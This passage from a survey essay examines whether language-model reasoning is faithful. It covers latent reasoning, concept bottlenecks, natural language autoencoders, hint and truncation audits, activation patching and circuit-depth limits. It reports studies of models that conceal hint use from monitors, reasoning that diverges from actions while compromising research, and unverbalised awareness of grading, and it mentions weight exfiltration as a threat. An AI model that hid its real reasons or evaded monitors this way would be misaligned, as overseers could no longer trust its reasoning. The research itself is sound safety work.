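Coconut did not need its latent steps on the graph task, because it can still read the question when it answers. On word problems, it lost almost four-fifths of its correct answers without them. The version trained on an altered schedule did better on word problems without its latent steps, so those steps were causing some of its wrong answers.

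A second experiment came closer to testing whether the answer changes accordingly. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on one problem but replaced its latent states with those from another. On word problems, replacing all the states moved the output of both Coconut and CODI strongly towards the other problem's answer. On the graph task, the replacement had no effect.

On the graph task, Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's latent steps appeared to hold several possible routes at once and gradually narrow them down, like a systematic search. This seemed to show latent reasoning at work. Aswal and colleagues later found the same pattern in the model with pause tokens, which has no latent step to feed into the next. They conclude that researchers should treat latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

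### A property every network has

Whether hidden reasoning causes the answer depends on which hidden states count as the reasoning. If only the designated latent steps count, then the claim is substantive, and for Coconut it was true of word problems and false of the graph task. If all the hidden states count, the claim is true of every transformer. Let h be the hidden states at all positions after some layer, or after some loop. For an answer of one token,

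p(a | q, h) = p(a | h),

because the later layers receive only h. CASE needed a mask to secure this condition for the hidden states at the reasoning tokens, but here it holds automatically. Even the silent machine satisfies it, since the hint has to pass through its hidden states to reach the answer.

A defender of latent reasoning can accept this and reply that causal faithfulness was never the hard part. That seems right, but then the whole difficulty lies in reading the states. People wanted faithful reasoning so that they could find out why a model answered as it did, and they can't learn that from a list of several thousand numbers. They also need readable states to check whether the process meets the requirement of being procedurally correct.

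One way to read the hidden computation, suggested by Zhu and colleagues, is to convert the state after each loop into words. On the Quora pairs, this might give "false, true, true". Such a record shows when the answer changed but not why. Looping also doesn't solve the problem of unfaithful written reasoning. Some versions of Ouro are trained to reason at length in words, and a looped model can bypass its written reasoning as easily as an ordinary model can.

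### Naming the hidden quantities in advance

One way to make a hidden state readable is to decide beforehand what its numbers stand for. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues had a network score a fixed list of named concepts from an image and then predict the answer from those scores alone. The scores serve as a reasoning bottleneck in place of prose. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see how the grade changes.

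The scores can carry more than their names suggest. Suppose that every question in a set is medical, and that each contains a hint, 0 or 1, that gives the correct answer. The model has a single concept, "this question is medical". It scores the concept 0.90 when the hint is 0 and 0.92 when the hint is 1. The answering part then computes

1000 × (score − 0.91),

which gives −10 or +10, and answers 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is positive. It follows the hint every time, though anyone who reads the scores sees only a model that is about 90% sure each question is medical. Researchers call this leakage.

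Training both parts together would reward this code. The loss on a concept that is present is −ln(score), which averages 0.09437 for the two scores, compared with 0.09431 if the model always wrote 0.91. The code therefore adds 0.00006 to the concept loss but cuts the loss on the answer from 0.69, the level for guessing, to almost nothing. Leakage also makes corrections have unintended effects. If a person confirms that the question is medical by raising the score to 1, the result is +90, so the model answers 1 whatever the hint.

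Rounding each score to 0 or 1 stops this particular leak, since 0.90 and 0.92 both become 1. Koh and colleagues also tried training the answering part on the concepts people had marked as present, instead of on predicted scores, so it could not learn such a code. But rounding removes the uncertainty in the scores along with the hidden message, and a long list of yes-or-no concepts can still carry a message if the model learns to get a few of them wrong in a way that encodes it.

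No list of named concepts is enough for a language model to choose the next word. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes one model that classifies text using only concept scores, and another that generates text using both concept scores and unnamed units. To keep concept information out of the unnamed units, a classifier is trained to recover the concepts from them, while the units are trained to make it fail. This makes the concept scores more useful for steering the text, but the model can still bypass them through the unnamed units, and only training discourages it from doing so.

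### Training a state to play a stated role

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues proposed in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022), specifies what a hidden state should do. It starts from a causal model that a person has written down. For adding three numbers, the model might be

S = a + b, then answer = S + c.

The developer chooses a group of hidden units to stand for S and trains the network as follows:

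1. Run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and save the values of the chosen units.
2. Run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but overwrite those units with the saved values.
3. Work out what the causal model gives for the same swap. S becomes 9 and c is still 3, so the answer should be 12.
4. Adjust the weights to make 12 more likely.

If the network agrees with the causal model on every possible swap, the chosen units play the same causal role as S. A person can then say both what those units represent and what would happen if they changed, which a concept score with leakage does not allow. The method trains the network to pass the transplant test that auditors use.

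This method requires someone to know the right procedure first, which is realistic for sums and some logic problems but not for an open question about a contract or a diagnosis. The causal model also constrains only the parts of the computation it specifies. A professor's suggested answer in the prompt could still affect the result through other units, unless the training includes swaps in which the suggestion differs. And because the agreement comes from training, it may fail on inputs unlike the training examples.

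### Describing a hidden state in English

Natural language autoencoders need no list of concepts and no causal model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The verbalizer receives one hidden state, h, and writes a short English description of it, z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector,

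‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR is the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, earning more when its description leads to a closer match.

This objective does not require readable English, so the developers first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each state. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style. The finished systems for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states, where always guessing the average state would score 0%.

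The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the descriptions suggested it was using an answer it had already worked out. A separate method that traces influence inside the network supported this account.

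But the descriptions contain many false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for recurring themes and checking them by other means. Unlike a concept bottleneck, the method leaves the original model unchanged. A separate network writes the description afterwards, and the description plays no part in the answer, so the method is a form of inspection.

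### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld argued that successful reconstruction is little evidence that a description is a good explanation. They consider a description in two parts, first that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and second that it reflects a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The first part identifies a region of the space of hidden states, which may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part is a claim about what the state does. If it were deleted, or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only as far as the change in wording moved the rebuilt vector, regardless of which claim was true.

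Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Suppose the verbalizer writes "calm" wherever it would have written "angry", and the reverse, and the reconstructor undoes the swap before it rebuilds the state. If AV is the verbalizer and σ is the swap, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV,

where ∘ means that the step on its right happens first. The rebuilt vectors are identical, so every reconstruction score is too, but the reader now gets the wrong emotion every time. No score of this kind, however high, can guarantee that a person reading the description learns the truth.

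A trained system need not behave this badly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. Swapped meanings could survive translation, though training on English summaries makes a wholesale swap unlikely. Denamganaï acknowledges that reconstruction and usefulness may go together in the systems that training actually produces. Zhang and Turner provide a counterexample. They started an autoencoder on implausible descriptions, and it reached almost the same reconstruction score as the standard one (0.68 against 0.70) with about a tenth as many plausible claims.

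Denamganaï also measured how much a reader learns about a conversation from the autoencoder's description, compared with the transcript. For each conversation, one language model wrote a true account and several false ones that differed from it in a claim or two, and another model, the judge, had to pick the true one. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched a judge given evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% meant a perfect judge. The judge scored 92% to 100% with the transcript, but with the description it scored 12% for one of the two models studied and about 25% for the other. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation a hidden state came from, as Šekrst and Geld's argument would predict.

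### Can steering supply the missing test?

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments in the original paper. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, and the description of its state at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt a vector from each version of the description, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's hidden state. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending its line with "rabbit", and roughly half the time it produced a line about a mouse or a house.

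Another experiment is more persuasive because the edited words didn't name the new output. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the difference between the two versions made odd numbers much more common. A random vector of the same kind worked less well. The description had evidently captured something that influenced the choice.

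Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words matter, but they argue that each new word directs the reconstructor to a different region. The evidence about what the state does, they say, came from steering the model and watching its output. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a word that picked out the same region but described it wrongly. They add that the result doesn't show whether the state is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of output, since all of these could respond in the same way.

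They are right about the score. But a description together with a successful steering test is better evidence than the description alone, and they propose making such tests routine. A program would edit the part of a description that covers what a state does. If the edit didn't change the rebuilt vector, the program would mark the claim as unverified. Otherwise, it would steer the model with the difference and check whether the model's behaviour changed as claimed. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that matching hidden states may fail to carry over the behaviour they normally produce, which is another reason to check behaviour directly.

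For now, the autoencoder descriptions seldom make testable causal claims. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and measured which changes to the prompt affected them. In one case, Gemma misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another model then had to predict the effects of such changes. It did no better with access to the autoencoder descriptions than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

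Denamganaï found a similar result when testing whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A probe could detect this from the hidden state, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a hint test on Qwen3 8B and found no improvement after the first 100 rounds of training. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe result is evidence against this, at least for the two models tested, and suggests that the information can be present in the hidden state without appearing in the descriptions.

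Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen judged a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the writer's essay, so the descriptions can bring out knowledge that the model fails to report when asked. Rewarding true claims for the last 50 rounds of training made the descriptions more accurate, though applying the reward throughout made them vague. The reward can score only claims that somebody can check against the text. Testing claims about why the model acted would still require an intervention, such as steering. A steering test could work even for a suspected hidden goal, because it requires only a prediction about behaviour.

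## The case for leaving the model alone and testing its reasoning afterwards

A steering test requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders. But many audits only require sending the model a text and reading the reply, which any customer can do. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models this way, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for one or two dollars per model and task.

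The main argument for inspection is that it works on the models people already use, while a reasoning bottleneck helps only people who use a system that has one. Inspection changes nothing in the model, so it can't lower accuracy as a bottleneck can. It can also reveal failures that no designer thought to prevent. Even designers depend on it for this. Wang and colleagues, for example, learned from a test that their mask could backfire on true-or-false questions.

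### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, by biasing the worked examples in a prompt towards certain answers. As Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe it, the model's answers followed the bias while its reasoning gave a different explanation. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a later form of the test on 12 models with public weights:

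1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Have another model judge whether the reasoning from the second run acknowledges the hint.

Usually nobody can check a model's account of its reasoning, because nobody knows why it gave a particular answer. In this test, the tester changes only a hint in the prompt and sees the answer change, so apart from a few switches that happen by chance, the hint must have influenced the answer. The tester can then test the computation-to-text link by checking whether the text reports that influence.

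Checking whether a model mentions a hint that influenced it doesn't show whether its answer depends on its written reasoning. In an example from Anthropic, a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer includes a hint pointing to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. Its answer may well depend on that argument, even though the argument is a false account of why the model chose fish. A machine that produces its answer and an accurate explanation in parallel has the opposite fault. Its answer doesn't depend on the explanation, but it would pass the test.

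In April 2025, Anthropic published results for two reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For more worrying hints, such as an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorized access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

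In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints favoured. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings their reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. In those settings, a monitor that looked for an admission of cheating would have missed almost every case. However, the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and a model may be less able to leave out a cause of its answer when it needs written reasoning to solve the problem.

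Young found much higher rates. Across 10,276 switched answers, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint mattered more than model size, which explained almost none of this variation. The rate was 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, 53.9% for the professor, and 79.4% for a stolen answer key. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young used blunter hints and a different judge, so these rates are better for comparing models within one study than across studies.

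The test also revealed a gap between models' reasoning and their replies that a designer might not have thought to look for. Reasoning models write their reasoning in a separate section before the reply to the user. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of these sections but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the reply in 55.4% of them, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. Someone who reads only the replies would therefore miss most of the influences that a reader of the reasoning could catch.

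### Cutting, corrupting and blanking the text

Lanham and colleagues developed tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each problem from a model with 175 billion parameters, then changed the reasoning and asked the model to answer given both the question and the changed reasoning.

The truncation test cuts the reasoning off after each sentence, like the early-answering measure in Wang and colleagues' tests of CASE. Lanham and colleagues recorded how often the model's answer at each cut, including one that left no reasoning, matched its answer after the full text. The score is the area above the curve of match rate against the share of text kept, which is 0 if the answers match at every cut.

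For the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued its reasoning from there. The score works in the same way. These are the results for six of their eight sets of questions:

| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy gained from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
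| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On the easier science questions, the model was already 96% accurate without reasoning, and the reasoning text made almost no difference to its answers. On the logic exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on the text more than in any other question set except algebra. A developer therefore can't judge how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning from how much the reasoning improves accuracy.

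Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model can often predict the answer without written reasoning. Truncation can show that a model could have reached its answer without the reasoning, but not that it didn't use the reasoning when it was there.

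Reasoning text can also help a model in ways that don't depend on its meaning. The extra tokens might give the model room for computation that it never writes down. But when Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots of up to the same length, the model was no more accurate than with no reasoning at all. The phrasing could also contain a hidden code, but accuracy stayed almost the same when a second model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question. These results are good evidence that the 2023 model relied on neither, though rewording would not remove a code based on which facts the reasoning mentions.

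### Removing one sentence at a time

Truncation removes everything after a certain point, so it can't isolate the contribution of one sentence. Basu and Chakraborty split each piece of reasoning into its n sentences and ran 2n + 3 tests on it. They removed each sentence in turn, showed each sentence without the others, and shuffled the order three times. Their main score is

(share of sentences whose removal changes the answer) × (1 − share that recover the answer alone).

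One task was to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five reasoning steps, and removing any one of them left its verdict negative. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine steps, and its verdict switched to positive when the step about "very, very" strengthening the criticism was removed.

The table gives percentages for seven of the models. "Removal" means taking out a sentence changed the answer, and "alone" means a single sentence recovered it.

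| Model | Reviews: removal | Reviews: alone | School maths: removal | School maths: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 98.9 | 10.9 | 88.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

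Basu and Chakraborty classify the last two as models trained to reason by reinforcement learning and the other five as general-purpose models. They conclude that this training makes a model use its reasoning, and that most models without it write "decorative" text.

The high scores are doubtful for the same reason as CASE's filler scores on StrategyQA. With only two possible verdicts, o4-mini recovered the answer just 1.6% of the time, far less often than guessing would, so the software probably couldn't parse most of its replies. The removal test would also have counted unparsed replies as changed answers. The researchers had already found this problem with Claude Opus on news topics, where fixing the parsing cut the removal figure from 73% to 3.5%.

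The grouping of models by training is also doubtful. Young lists GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 as trained by reinforcement learning, and GPT-OSS-120B's answers hardly depend on any single sentence of its reasoning. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and Basu and Chakraborty inferred the training from the behaviour they were trying to explain.

Unreadable replies can't account for the low scores, because they would raise the removal figure. But a low score doesn't mean the model ignored its text. Two sentences may carry the same information, so that removing either one changes nothing. Basu and Chakraborty reply that explaining GPT-5.4's 0.1% this way would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, which is absurd. That calculation is mistaken, because two sentences that each state the verdict are enough to reduce the figure to zero. Writing out its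 reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy in maths by 55 points, yet removing a sentence changed under 4% of its answers, perhaps because later sentences often repeated the result.

Comparing each model with itself avoids some of these problems. The researchers wrote some reviews with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". On single-cue reviews, removing a sentence from the model's reasoning changed 8% of answers for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3% for Claude Opus and 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. On reviews with conflicting cues, the figures were 28%, 35% and 30%. The same model can depend on its written reasoning for one kind of question and hardly at all for another, so an audit on one task is a poor predictor of how faithful the reasoning will be on a different task.

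### One problem from start to finish

A problem from Lanham and colleagues shows how the tests fit together. Of all Huhulians, 30% own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of Huhulians have at least four? The options are .084% (A), 24% (B), 4.67% (C), 7.2% (D) and 15.6% (E). In outline, the model wrote:

1. 30% of Huhulians own at least one television.
2. Of those, 24% own at least four.
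3. So 24% of 30%, or 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%, own at least four.
4. The correct answer is D.

The model then answered D. Lanham and colleagues show what happened when they planted a mistake in the reasoning for this problem. The outcomes in the next table are invented to show how an auditor would score the other tests.

| Test | What the auditor does | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | adds a professor's opinion in favour of E | D |
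| Truncation | keeps the first 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 sentences | B, B, D, D, D |
| Removal | takes out sentence 1, 2, 3 or 4 | D, D, D, D |
| Single sentence | shows only sentence 1, 2, 3 or 4 | B, B, D, D |

The hint had no effect, so the auditor learns nothing from this problem about how the model's computation relates to its text. Hints often fail to change the answer. In Young's tests, they changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

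In the truncation test, the answer stops changing after the second sentence. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts these tests to single problems and classifies the reasoning after a given step as unfaithful if dots can replace all of it without changing the answer. If dots gave the same result as truncation, this strict rule would classify the third sentence, which contains the multiplication, as unfaithful. But the model might do the multiplication unaided when that sentence is missing and copy the result from it when it is there.

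Removing any one of the four sentences doesn't change the answer, and two of them are each enough to recover it alone. The score is therefore 0 × (1 − 0.5) = 0, the lowest possible. But a model that always copied the last result in its text would give the same answers when sentences were removed. Without sentence 4, it would still copy 7.2% from sentence 3. The auditor could easily conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the text at all, even though it was copied from there.

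The planted mistake is more informative. When the second sentence said 20% instead of 24%, the real model wrote that 20% of 30% is 6%, then chose C, or 4.67%. The text therefore affected the answer, but the new answer doesn't clearly follow from the edit, because 6% is not among the options and D is slightly closer to it than C is. An auditor could instead write 52%, and since 52% of 30% is 15.6%, the edited reasoning would lead to E. If the model then answers E, the auditor has shown that the answer follows this figure in the way that causal faithfulness requires.

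If the model still answers D, the auditor has to read what it wrote after the edit. The model may have corrected the error there, in which case the answer can still come from the text.

### Auditing agents

That ambiguity is a serious problem for *Project Ariadne*, which applies the planted-mistake test to agents, systems in which a model works through a task over several steps. The test reverses the logic of the agent's first step, lets the agent redo the later steps, and has another model compare the final answer with the original. An unchanged answer counts as a violation of faithfulness. But *Project Ariadne* reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer, so many of the violations may be cases where the agent openly corrected the mistake.

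The figures are also inconsistent. *Project Ariadne* announces 500 queries but reports results for 30 pieces of reasoning, with violation rates of 92% for general knowledge and 96% for science. A rate that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 cases and one that rounds to 96% needs at least 23, for a total of at least 35, more than the 30 reported. The paper offers a procedure that others could run with better controls, but no usable estimate of how often agents are unfaithful.

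Developers also compare an agent's written reasoning with its actions. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that in test runs where Claude Mythos Preview continued an attempt to compromise research, its reasoning and behaviour disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls the written reasoning of the later Opus 4.8 "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Such a comparison can expose a plan that the text leaves out, but agreement between the two doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the actions.

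### Measuring inside the network

A model can lose most of its confidence in an answer without changing it, and a count of changed answers misses this. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the loss directly. They corrupted one step, for instance by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, deleted all later steps, and compared the model's scores for possible next tokens. The margin m is the score of the correct answer minus that of its best rival, scaled so that different models are comparable. Their measure is

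100 × (m before − m after) ÷ |m before|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the result is −50, which means damaging the reasoning made the model more confident.

On school word problems, the measure was 96.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma 2 9B. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, it was 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5 respectively, though all three models answered at least 99% of the puzzles correctly. Accuracy alone would not have shown that Gemma became more confident, on average, when its reasoning on these puzzles was wrong and incomplete.

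The high scores are harder to interpret because the test both plants an error and removes the rest of the text. On word problems, the missing final steps could account for most of the lost confidence. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design mixes the two effects. They also report that reasoning stops mattering about 70% to 85% of the way through, but on the logic puzzles the effect peaked at the last step for two of the three models.

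Activation patching leaves the words in place and replaces the hidden states computed from them. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) ran a model once with reasoning and once without. At a chosen layer of the first run, they overwrote the hidden states at the reasoning tokens with states from the second run. They then measured the drop, d, in the log-probability of a reference answer. Overwriting states can disrupt a network wherever it happens, so they also patched the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning and measured that drop, c. The index for the layer is

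max(0, d − c) ÷ (d + c),

and they set it to 0 when both drops are tiny. Drops of 0.9 and 0.1 give an index of 0.8, while equal drops give 0.

The study tested 11 small open models on StrategyQA. Averaged over all layers, the index was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which Microsoft trained specifically to reason, and 0.0065 for Phi-4, which is almost four times as large. It was zero for Qwen3 4B. On school word problems, the index tended to be higher when a problem needed more calculation. The individual figures may be unreliable, because two different models have identical results in every column except the name. The study also shows only 20 prompts for each of several models.

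Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a model can have a low index without bypassing its reasoning. If the answering position reads the text at layer 5, overwriting the text's hidden states at layer 20 comes too late to matter, so the index at that layer is zero. Even the relay machine could have a low average if it read its text in a single layer. A high index doesn't show that the words mattered either, because hidden states can carry more than the words, as they can under Wang and colleagues' mask. Patching therefore tests the link between text and answer only if the text is taken to include its hidden states.

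In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took internal features from a run whose prompt included worked solutions and patched them into a run whose prompt had none. This raised the probability of the right answer in a model with 2.8 billion weights but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The features came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the result reflects the effect of the worked examples, not of the model's own text.

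Inspecting a model's internals can also reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write down. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, it found significant rates of reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always put into words. A test that only edits the text could not have detected the unwritten reasoning.

### What a developer can do after a bad result

Basu and Chakraborty tried prompting for better reasoning. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but the share whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Another prompt raised the share from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy on the reviews fell from 95% to 76%.

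Retraining can do more if it targets the failure that testing found. If a hint test shows that the text leaves out a known cause, the developer can reward the model for disclosing it, as Hase and Potts did. If editing the text doesn't change the answer, the developer can reward the model for responding to edits, as Akter and colleagues did. Training on harder problems may not be enough. Anthropic found that it made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

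Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model whenever removing a step changes its answer. They tried this on 200 problems with a model of 1.5 billion weights and reported a higher average reward, but didn't measure whether the answers depended more on the steps than before. A version with a "safety certificate" requires a Kullback–Leibler divergence to stay above −0.05, which every model satisfies because this divergence is never negative.

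A developer can also assign a task to a different model. Lanham and colleagues suggest choosing a smaller model when its answers depend more on its stated reasoning, though this may reduce accuracy. If a step fails the audit and can be written as code, an interpreter can run it instead. The developer can thus use the audit to find where a built-in guarantee is worth its drawbacks, and leave the rest of the system alone.

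If no replacement is good enough, the developer can keep using the model for its answers and stop presenting its text as the reason for them. A monitor should then read the reasoning section as well as the reply, and check actions against both. Any retrained model needs a new audit, preferably with a test not used in training, since a model may learn to pass a familiar test while still using the shortcut.

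## The case that hard tasks already make written reasoning necessary

For some tasks, the structure of an ordinary transformer may be enough to show, without an audit, that its answers depend on the reasoning text. A transformer can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces its next token. If a task takes more steps than that, the model can succeed only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Developers then don't need to hide the question or retrain the model to make its answers depend on that text.

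Korbak and colleagues made this a safety argument. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, would probably take elaborate planning, which requires working memory to hold intermediate results. In a transformer, a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text, where a monitor can read it. *Ceiling of a Task*, from September 2026, proves a version of the working-memory claim, which concerns what a network can compute.

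### Why one pass is shallow

In a single pass through a network with L layers, each hidden state depends only on hidden states one layer below, at the same position or earlier ones, so information can take at most L steps between the input and the output. A longer prompt adds hidden states to each layer but doesn't add layers. When the model writes a token and reads it back in, another L layers can process that token. Writing T tokens gives T passes in a row.

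The hidden states stored at earlier tokens are subject to the same limit. A single new pass over the question and the finished text would reproduce all of them, so computing them takes no more sequential steps than one pass can perform.

Complexity theorists describe such computations as circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The gates here are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can take any number of inputs. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a depth that stays constant as the input length n grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that one pass of a fixed transformer fits within TC⁰ if the number of bits it uses to store each number grows only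 as log n.

*Ceiling of a Task* calls these circuits shallow. They are not weak, since they can add up n numbers, multiply, divide and sort.

### The ceiling and the three theorems

The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. For inputs of length n, with x for a random question and y(x) for its correct answer,

ceiling = the highest value of Pr[ C(x) = y(x) ] over all circuits C with depth at most d and size at most nˢ.

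The limits d and s must be set before the input length n, because a large enough circuit could store the answer to every input of a given length. A task is "maximally serial" if, for every choice of d and s, the ceiling falls to chance as n grows.

**Necessity.** Suppose someone replaces the model's reasoning text with something that doesn't depend on what the text said, such as dots, random tokens or the question again. The Necessity theorem shows that the model's accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling. The proof joins two circuits:

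1. A shallow circuit produces the replacement from the question. Call its depth d₁.
2. The model reads the question and the replacement, and answers in one pass. This is also a shallow circuit, with depth d₂.
3. Feeding the output of the first circuit into the second gives a circuit of depth d₁ + d₂. Neither depth grows with the question, so the combined circuit is shallow too.
4. The combined circuit is right exactly as often as the model with its text replaced. No shallow circuit of that depth and size can beat the ceiling, so neither can the model.

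If a model is right 90% of the time with its text and the ceiling without that text is 20%, replacing the text must lower accuracy by at least 70 points. The proof uses only the shape of the network, so the theorem holds for every setting of the weights, as a guarantee by construction would. But the theorem limits average accuracy over a whole task, whereas a reasoning bottleneck guarantees something about each answer.

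The second theorem limits how closely a shallow circuit can imitate the model's written text. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of texts, averaged over questions. Replacing the model's text with the circuit's changes the model's accuracy by at most this distance and leaves it at or below the ceiling. The distance is therefore at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling, or 0.7 in the example. To beat the ceiling on a serial task, a model has to write tokens that build on one another over more and more rounds as the questions get longer.

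The model produces its answer in one pass after the written reasoning ends, so a shallow circuit given the question and the finished reasoning can be at least as accurate as the model.

### Five cards in a row

The main test case in *Ceiling of a Task* is a problem about combining rearrangements. Five cards start in the order A B C D E, and there are two possible moves. F moves the third card to first place, and L moves the fifth card to third place. The task is to find the order of the cards after F, L, F, L.

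| Move | Cards afterwards |
|---|---|
| F | C A B D E |
| L | C A E B D |
| F | E C A B D |
| L | E C D A B |

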